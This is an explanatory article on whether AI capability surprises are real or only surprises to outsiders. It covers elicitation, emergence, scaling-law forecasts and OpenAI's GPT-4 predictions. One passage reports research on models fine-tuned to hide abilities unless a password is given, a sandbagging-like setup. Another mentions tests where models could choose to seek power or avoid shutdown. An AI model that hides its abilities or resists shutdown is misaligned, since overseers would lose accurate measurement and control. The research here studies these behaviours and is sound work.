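# Are AI capability surprises real, or only surprises to outsiders?

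## What a capability surprise is, and who can be surprised

A capability surprise is a gap between what a particular group of people expected an AI system to be able to do by a given date and what it could do by then. The term is mostly used for large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of it and also pick up other abilities, such as translating, writing software or solving mathematical problems. Engineers design and run a training process and then test the resulting model, rather than programming each ability individually, so the model's abilities can differ from what anyone expected.

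The public usually learns of a new AI ability when a company releases a model, so the ability looks sudden. The people who built the model may have known about it for months, or it may have surprised them too a few weeks before the release. These cases look the same from outside, but they call for different responses from a regulator, because a reporting requirement can reveal only what the company already knows.

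The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A model that fails a problem when given only the question may solve it with a calculator and more time to work, so the claim that a model can do something is incomplete unless it includes the conditions.

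### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. To build one, developers first collect and clean text, code and images, mostly from the internet. They then pretrain the model, which is the first phase of training. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) over billions or trillions of examples to improve its predictions. Bengio and colleagues say pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

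Developers follow pretraining with a quantity called the loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in material it did not train on. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \dots, t_N$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. At one half, the loss is about 0.69. Lower is better.

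Loss is averaged over all the tokens a model predicts, so it is a poor guide to any single ability. Suppose a 1,000-token passage of worked mathematics ends with a one-token answer. If training raises the model's probability for that token from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else, the average loss on the passage falls by $\ln(90)/1000$, or about 0.0045. The model now usually gets the answer right, but the improvement would barely show on a chart of the loss.

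During pretraining, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test much as they would a finished model. They also save checkpoints during the next phase, post-training, which refines the model with chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This shift probably makes a model's final abilities harder to predict, because a forecast based only on pretraining leaves out more of what determines them.

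The developer then connects the model to other software, such as web search or a program that lets it plan and carry out long tasks, and the first people to use the combined system are often the developer's own employees. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers test and use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, though some systems may never be released.

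Releasing a model and disclosing what it can do are separate acts, though they often happen on the same day. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes an OpenAI model that was publicly known to have reached gold-medal level on the world's leading mathematics competition but would stay unreleased for months. A company can also release a model without mentioning something it can do.

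### Bringing out what a model can do

Testers have to bring out what a model can already do, using prompting, tools and further training. This is called elicitation, and when it is weak, the model gets low scores that look like real limits. Safety policies reflect this concern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists among those elements an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities.

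In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) studied how much testers can miss. They fine-tuned language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those known abilities without it. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task often sufficed for full recovery. Fine-tuning on one hidden ability sometimes brought back others, even ones behind a different password. This is good news for testers who know which ability to look for and can demonstrate it. But the abilities most likely to surprise people are those nobody can demonstrate well, for instance because the model is better at the task than the human demonstrators, and Greenblatt and Roger warn that the method may fail in such cases.

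It can also be hard to tell whether an ability that appears after more training was there before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as training that only makes accessible behaviours more reliable, and creation as training that expands the set of reachable behaviours. If a model solved a problem once in fifty attempts before the training and solves it forty times in fifty afterwards, the solution was already within reach, and a more patient tester would have found it. But if the earlier model would not have produced the solution in any practical number of attempts, the ability was not yet there for testers to find or for anyone at the company to hide.

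### Who could know, and when

People can learn of a model's ability at four stages, each with different evidence. Before training, there are only forecasts. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit that issues guidance to developers, recommends forecasting a model's intended capabilities before development starts, beginning at small scale, and updating the forecasts as internal test results come in. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company similarly picks comparable models as a reference class and outlines the capabilities it expects. During training, the evidence is the loss and the checkpoints. After internal testing, the developer has scores from a nearly finished model, obtained with serious elicitation. After release, millions of people try things that no tester thought of, and even the developer may learn of abilities it missed.

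Six groups stand at different distances from this evidence:

| Group | Before training | During training | After internal testing | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Forecasts from smaller and earlier models | Loss, checkpoint tests | Full test results | Users' discoveries |
| Other staff | Plans, in part | Whatever the team shares | Their own use of the model | Users' discoveries |
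| Rival companies | Forecasts for their own models | Results from their own models | Results from their own models | Their own tests of the released model |
| Outside evaluators and officials with early access | Usually public trends only | Checkpoints, if the company offers them | Their own tests, within the access they have | Wider testing |
| Forecasters | Public trends | Public trends | Public trends and any announcement | Published scores |
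| The public | News coverage | News coverage | Any announcement | Direct use |

Rival companies cannot see each other's models, but they train similar ones by similar methods, so they may learn more about a competitor's model from their own checkpoints than they could from any public source. Outside evaluators depend on invitations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Everyone further out works from published material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating, because most research happens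 inside the leading companies.

Even people equally close to the evidence can hold very different expectations. When METR published findings in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the result did not surprise him, but that he was surprised by how many informed people it did surprise, including METR's own team. A claim that "experts were surprised" should therefore also specify which experts and when.

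### Unforeseen, undisclosed, overlooked

An unforeseen capability is one that nobody expected, including the developer. An undisclosed capability is one that the developer had measured or expected but had not yet made public. An overlooked capability is one that most people had not noticed, although public information already pointed to it.

Bengio and colleagues draw a distinction close to the one between unforeseen and undisclosed capabilities. They separate gaps in scientific understanding, which mean developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, from information asymmetries, where developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't. They point out that solving the scientific problem would leave the asymmetry in place. Their glossary defines "emergent capabilities" as those that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training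 setup. "Unforeseen" is a weaker term, since an ability can go unforeseen either because prediction was impossible or because nobody tried to predict it.

The progress of coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, is a plausible example of an overlooked capability in 2025. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), a newsletter article by Shakeel Hashim, cited METR's published measurements, in which the best model tested by December 2025 had an even chance of completing software tasks of up to 2 hours 53 minutes, against 41 minutes for the best model a year earlier. Yet much of the year's commentary was about whether progress was slowing. Hashim attributed this to the fact that most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use coding agents. The measurements were public, and Hashim cites no survey to support his judgement that most people missed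 them.

### One invented release

All three labels can apply to one ability in one model. The company, model and figures in this example are invented. Larkfield, an AI developer, is building a model called Larkfield 4. In one of Larkfield's tests, a model has to write working attacks on 100 known software flaws.

- 3 March 2025: before training starts, the research team records a forecast of 10 out of 100. Outside forecasters expect about the same.
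- 9 June: a checkpoint scores 12 with plain prompting.
- 7 July: after fine-tuning, and with software tools attached, the model scores 64. Staff begin to use it that week.
- 11 August: a government testing institute gets access and confirms the score.
- 15 September: Larkfield releases the model. The figure of 64 stands deep in a 200-page technical document.
- 21 November: newspapers report a wave of break-ins by criminals using the model, and a minister calls the ability a bolt from the blue.

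On 7 July the ability was unforeseen. It surprised the research team and would have surprised anyone else who heard of it. It was then undisclosed. The testing institute learned of it after 35 days, and everyone else could have learned of it after 70. These intervals are the lead times, the developer's head start over each group. From 15 September the public overlooked the ability for another 67 days, although the number was available. The minister, a rival's engineers and Larkfield's own researchers could each truthfully say that the ability had surprised them, each on a different date.

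If the work between June and July only elicited an ability that the June checkpoint already had, Larkfield could have found it a month sooner by testing harder. If the fine-tuning created the ability, 12 was an accurate measurement of the June checkpoint.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that an ability was unforeseen is a forecast that the developer wrote down and dated before training, and that later tests contradicted. Documents of the kind Meta describes would serve this purpose if outsiders could read them. Statements of surprise after the event are much weaker evidence, because a company can gain from claiming either surprise, which excuses its silence, or foresight, which makes it look in command. Even a good internal forecast covers only one developer. If a rival's unreleased model had scored 50 on Larkfield's test in May, somebody would have seen the ability coming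 without outsiders knowing.

A capability was known but undisclosed if an internal result dated before the announcement showed the same ability at the same level. Larkfield's result of 12 in June does not show that it knew about the 64.

Calling a surprise "overlooked" requires public evidence from before the event and some sign, such as a survey, that most people had missed that evidence. In hindsight, somebody can find a paper or a forecaster that pointed to almost any advance, among many that pointed elsewhere. A signal should not count as public warning if no careful reader could have picked it out at the time.

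The labels matter because different kinds of surprise need different remedies. Disclosure can address an undisclosed capability, and it need not mean immediate publication. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares it to the responsible disclosure of security flaws, which does not require announcing a flaw as soon as it is found. AI Frontiers proposes using the period before public release as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get it. An overlooked capability instead needs attention, and more technical documentation could make the problem worse.

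Better forecasting and earlier testing, both of which METR asks for, might help with unforeseen capabilities, as might smaller steps from one model to the next. Disclosure and attention do not help. Reporting duties like those that California, New York and the European Union have begun to impose can reveal only what the developer has already found out. If the law had required Larkfield to report its model's score to the government in June, the company would have reported 12 out of 100, accurately and in good faith.

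## Experiments on whether jumps in ability can be foreseen

Whether Larkfield's researchers could have foreseen the 64 in June depends partly on how abilities grow. If an ability grows gradually, careful tests of smaller models or earlier checkpoints should give some warning. If it appears abruptly at a certain size, even thorough tests of a small model give little. Researchers have debated this since 2022, mostly by training or collecting models of different sizes and plotting their scores on a task against size.

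### The 2022 evidence for sudden jumps

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described what they called a paradox. A model's loss falls very regularly as developers add computation, data and parameters (the model's weights), but its scores on particular tasks can follow quite different patterns. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss lies close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, a pattern known as a scaling law.

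OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in several sizes. The versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version scored 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where random guessing would score about 25%. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

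Ganguli and colleagues gave the explanation illustrated by the 1,000-token mathematics passage, that a single task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. They compared it to one day's weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They also wrote that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities even after training, a notable statement because they worked for a developer themselves.

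Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The paper collected published results, including eight tasks tested by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model gets no further training. On each of these tasks, scores stayed near chance through a range of model sizes and then rose well above it. The size at which scores rose varied. On one set of arithmetic problems, it was 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA.

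Some techniques for improving models also helped only at large scale. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions improved larger models but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. A developer who tried either technique only on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

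The survey's most telling case of what insiders can foresee is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later scaled up PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance. The explanation OpenAI's researchers had suggested was therefore wrong, even though they had full access to GPT-3.

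### Smooth progress under a strict score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}.$$

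The table works this out for a ten-token answer, with the loss per token, $-\ln p$, alongside.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Between the first row and the second, the model eliminates three of its five errors, and the exact-match score rises by about 11 points. Between the second row and the last, it eliminates another one and a half errors, and the score rises by 49 points. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the model had suddenly learned the task somewhere after 0.8. Small tests make this worse because a model in the first row has about a 91% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, so it would usually score the same as a model that knows nothing.

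Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps. They then tested it on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

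Multiple-choice tests also produce jumps, because a model earns credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a two-option question, a model that raises the right option's probability from 10% to 49% gains no credit, but a further rise to 51% earns full credit. The Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth, falls from 0.81 to 0.26 over the first increase. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score on multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice grading. In image models, where they knew of no reported jumps, they could produce one by choosing a strict enough score.

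Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggested that this might put worries about unpredictable abilities "to bed". But Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they state that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Wei and colleagues had already warned in their survey that scoring by exact match could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would rise sharply. Whether jumps can be predicted seems to be the more important disagreement, because showing afterwards that a smooth curve lay underneath a jump is much easier than using the curve beforehand to say when the jump will come.

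### Whole answers, and jumps that survive a smooth score

Users mostly care about whole answers. A program with nine correct tokens out of ten usually doesn't run, and a bank can't use an account number with one wrong digit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, arguing that in many practical and policy-relevant settings, the measure that matters may itself be discontinuous. For a minister who wants to know whether a model can write a working attack on a software flaw, the relevant measure is whether the whole attack works. If the rate of working attacks rises from 0.1% to 60%, what people can do with the model has really changed, even if the underlying gains were gradual.

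The Stanford result gives reason to think that somebody with a finer measure could have foreseen such a surprise, though it doesn't make the surprise any less real.

Some jumps also appear under finer measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score as well as accuracy. All three measures improved suddenly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues likewise found that probability-based scoring did not remove the jumps on MMLU or on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes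 in a model's internal mechanisms.

Chance can also affect whether and when a model gains an ability. Developers set a model's weights at random before training, and each random start is called a seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their seeds and found that on some tasks they fell into separate clusters, with some models able to do the task and others not. The clusters remained under a continuous score, the loss on the token the model predicted worst. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same kind of randomness within training, in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. An ability appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for that task, and the timing varied from seed to seed.

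If this holds for large models, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability that a model of a certain size will have an ability, and a developer that trains one very expensive model sees only one outcome. But the largest model tested is several hundred times smaller than GPT-3, and the chance of having an ability rises with size. Luck may therefore matter only for abilities near the limit of what a model can learn.

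### Forecasting an ability before it appears

The harder practical problem is to forecast an ability while every available model still scores at chance. Snell and colleagues approached it through fine-tuning. They noticed that a model which fails a task when prompted can often do it after some training on examples, so fine-tuned models take off earlier than prompted ones. They described the take-off with

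$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B,$$

where $L$ is a model's pretraining loss, $B$ is roughly the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which the ability appears, and $A$ is how fast the score climbs after that. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the higher the loss at which the ability appeared, which is to say the weaker the model that could acquire it. They fitted this shift with a second formula,

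$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants estimated from the data. Running the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curves using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then checked the forecasts against 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. The four tasks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, school mathematics problems and a test of grammatical judgement. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss at take-off. They then held back the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked. On MMLU, it forecast successfully from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for the mathematics problems, 2.3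 for grammar and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

Snell and colleagues' own extrapolation suggests that an error of 0.1 in the loss can matter. They applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored below 0.2%. They forecast that performance would take off at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would require a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would correspond to a roughly threefold difference in size. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta had not trained a larger LLaMA 2. Snell and colleagues also contrast their fourfold range with the thousandfold range of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which concerned an ability that smaller models already showed.

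Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training altogether. They took the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks and found that three combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. They then predicted a model's error rate $E_m$ on some harder task from its position $S_m$ on the three combinations:

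$$\ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha.$$

This describes an S-shaped curve. If the right-hand side falls in equal steps of 2, accuracy might go from 2% to 12%, then 50%, 88% and 98%. With results from only a few models, such a curve can look like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues point out that many of the original charts had very few data points.

Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list. For unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, they fitted the relation on 47 weaker models and used it to predict 30 stronger ones. For two kinds of arithmetic, too many of those 47 models already scored nearly perfectly, so they cut the limit on training computation to a quarter and fitted the relation on fewer, weaker models. The forecasts were accurate and had much smaller errors than forecasts from training computation, even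 where the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. The method also used the results of clearly weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would do on tests of multi-step, agent-like work. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they later checked them against 20 new models released by September, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This is better evidence than most in this literature, because they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results.

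The method needs a model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks, which can't be measured until the model exists. A developer can instead estimate them from the computation it plans to use in training, because within a family of similar models the combined scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation. An outsider who doesn't know the developer's training plans can't do this as easily.

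Another weakness of both studies is that the forecasters tested their methods on abilities that larger models were already known to have acquired. Such tests show how well a method predicts when an ability will arrive, but they show little about false alarms, where the method predicts an ability that never arrives. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did test for false alarms, though only in small models. He trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed and tracked an ability called induction, which lets a model continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. A simpler internal component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. The time it formed predicted the order in which the models acquired induction almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a typical warning of about 15% of the training run.

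Howe then built an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The warning sign still appeared in all ten. A stricter rule that combined several internal signs gave no false alarms, but it depended on knowing the mechanism behind the ability, which nobody knows for most of the abilities that worry regulators.

### Rare behaviour in a finished model

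Some surprises come from the number of requests a model receives after release. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. If each request has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing some unwanted behaviour, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it, while 100,000 requests have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast such behaviour from small tests. For each request they estimated the probability $p$ that the model would respond in the unwanted way, even if it had not yet done so. They converted each probability to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, because statistical theory suggests that the highest scores in a large sample will then follow a straight line:

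$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,Q(n) + b,$$

where $Q(n)$ is the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and read off the worst case to expect among many more requests.

The tests covered dangerous information that models should withhold, and multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid shutdown. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For forecasts of the worst single request, across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%. The average error in those forecasts was roughly a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter because they give developers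 false comfort.

Jones and colleagues assumed the later requests would resemble the test requests, and they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. People trying to misuse a model adapt to it, so the assumption is weakest for the users a developer worries about most. The method forecasts how one model will behave with more use, and gives no information about the next, larger model.

### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

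Most of this work concerns pretraining, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted. Researchers have begun to look for similar regularities in reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), they fitted a curve to the early part of a training run that used 100,000 hours of graphics-chip time, and the run's final performance closely matched the curve. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, for mathematical reasoning, a power law fitted to early training estimated a run's final performance and predicted how efficiently larger models would learn.

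These forecasts are useful, but they come only once the run is under way. Comparing training methods is harder still. The 100,000-hour study found that methods level off at different heights, and that a method that looks better on a small budget can be worse on a large one. A company that switches methods between models, as companies often do, cannot simply extend the old curve to forecast the next model.

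The choice of measure matters here as well. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers agents in two computer-game environments, not language models. Its formulas predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more computation, and they worked much better for Elo, a chess-style rating, than for average score per game.

### Knowing which ability to measure

All these methods start with an ability that someone has named. Snell and colleagues needed several hundred worked examples of each task, Ruan and colleagues needed a benchmark with results for many models, and Jones and colleagues had to be able to recognise the behaviour when it occurred. An insider who has chosen the ability in advance has an advantage, because they can test unreleased checkpoints, fine-tune them and track the loss.

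Even then, a smooth measure may be hard to construct. Counting correct tokens works for arithmetic because each sum has one right answer. A program can be written correctly in many ways, so the number of tokens it shares with a reference solution is a poor measure of how close it is to working. A tester could give credit for intermediate steps, such as finding a flaw before exploiting it, but would have to work out those steps beforehand.

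Measuring everything would produce false alarms. BIG-Bench alone has more than 200 tasks and about 40 ways of scoring them, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that with so many combinations, some will show a jump by chance. A developer could instead have tracked a shorter list from one model to the next, such as the dozens of BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues pointed to, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than random guessing. This would have given some warning about those tasks, but none about an ability missing from the list.

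An ability can grow gradually and still surprise a model's makers. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models on recommending products or films, a job that companies normally give to specialised software and that researchers had seldom tried with large language models. With almost no special preparation, the models got better at it as they grew, without a sudden jump. Ganguli and colleagues still called the result surprising, and they learned of the ability because they decided to test for it.

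## What developers' own scaling measurements predicted

Researchers usually test forecasting methods on models that already exist. A developer can forecast a very large model's results before paying to train it, by training a series of small models in the same way and extrapolating from their results. If these scaling predictions are accurate and cover the abilities that later surprise the public, the developer knew roughly what was coming. OpenAI has published evidence on this twice, about GPT-4 in March 2023 and about its later models in November 2026.

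### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company explained that it couldn't feasibly do much tuning on a training run as large as GPT-4's. It needed methods that behaved predictably at every scale, and an accurate forecast from small models would show that it had them. OpenAI fitted the final loss of its small models to the formula

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c,$$

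where $C$ is the computation used in training, $a$ and $b$ are constants (with $b$ negative), and $c$ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer added.

In an invented example, if $C$ is 1 for the large model and $a = 0.3$, $b = -0.15$ and $c = 0.6$, a model with a ten-thousandth of the computation has a loss of 1.79. The loss is 1.45 at a thousandth, 1.20 at a hundredth, 1.02 at a tenth and 0.90 for the large model. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss above the floor of 0.6 by about 29%. Three exact measurements from small models would be enough to solve for the three constants and calculate the other losses. Real measurements contain noise, and a small error in the fit grows as the curve extends over several orders of magnitude.

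Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from small models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It used no partial results from GPT-4's training. The company reported that the prediction matched the final loss with high accuracy, but it showed this on a chart and gave no figure for the error.

Other researchers have found the same formula less reliable. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) used it to forecast the point at which one model would overtake another. The fitted curves captured the overall trend but put the crossover at more than ten times the actual scale. According to the paper, it is still unclear which techniques and conditions made OpenAI's extrapolation so accurate. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training computation, data and training method, and its charts set GPT-4's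 computation to 1 instead of stating the amount, so readers couldn't make the next forecast themselves.

OpenAI also forecast something closer to a practical ability, which was how often GPT-4 would write a working program. It used HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. For a group of problems $P$, it found that the results of small models roughly followed

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

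where $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The left-hand side is an average over the problems, and it reaches zero when every attempt at every problem succeeds.

Suppose a small model solves a typical problem once in 100 attempts, so the left-hand side is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6. If $k$ is 0.2, a model with 1,000 times the computation will have a value of 1.16, about a quarter as large, which corresponds to a pass rate of 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could predict a useful ability from results that look like almost complete failure.

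OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. It based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI charted. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

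OpenAI's forecast is unusually good evidence of foresight because it was specific and the company wrote it down before it could have known the result, although readers have only OpenAI's word for the timing. GPT-4 went on to solve 67% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, against 48% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. This progress may have surprised the public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and first disclosed its programming ability, but the company had expected it.

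However, the method can't predict performance on problems that small models never solve, because there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI could therefore include a problem only if every small model solved it at least once in a large number of attempts. An ability that would surprise the developer is likely to be one that its small models don't show at all.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers forecast how their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. They extrapolated the loss on the correct answers from smaller models, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into the percentage of questions answered correctly. The extrapolation spanned four orders of magnitude in computation and slightly underestimated the model's score.

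Meta's second step is less reliable than its first, because the loss on the right answer only roughly predicts a multiple-choice score. The choice of test also made the forecast easier. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-3.5 answered 85% of the ARC Challenge questions correctly, so Meta was predicting further progress in a well-known ability.

### A trend that reversed

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In the task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was the right decision. If a player has a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50, the bet loses $35 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the player won.

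The solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because in each one the outcome matches the odds, with good bets winning and bad bets losing. A model can therefore match every example by using only the outcome, and it will then give the wrong answer when a bad bet happens to win.

Small models scored about as well as random guessing on this task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that larger ones did worse than chance, starting at about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. Then OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models couldn't find the shortcut, the mid-sized ones relied on it, and GPT-4 worked out the odds. Anyone extending the curve from the earlier models would have predicted an even worse score for GPT-4, and nothing in the earlier scores indicated where the curve would turn.

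OpenAI ended its discussion by saying that it planned to refine its methods and register predictions "across various capabilities" before it began training future large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It is unclear whether OpenAI registered any. Dated forecasts for GPT-5 or GPT-6, published with the results, would show which of those models' abilities the company had expected. When OpenAI next described its scaling measurements in detail, it matched abilities to losses in retrospect.

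### The 2026 loss figures

That account is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development. He published it on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). It gives the loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, which companies usually treat as a trade secret. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

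Hindustan Times reported that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. In 2023 the company also measured GPT-4's loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. Unlike public text, private code is unlikely to have entered the training data by accident, so a model is unlikely to score well by having memorised it.

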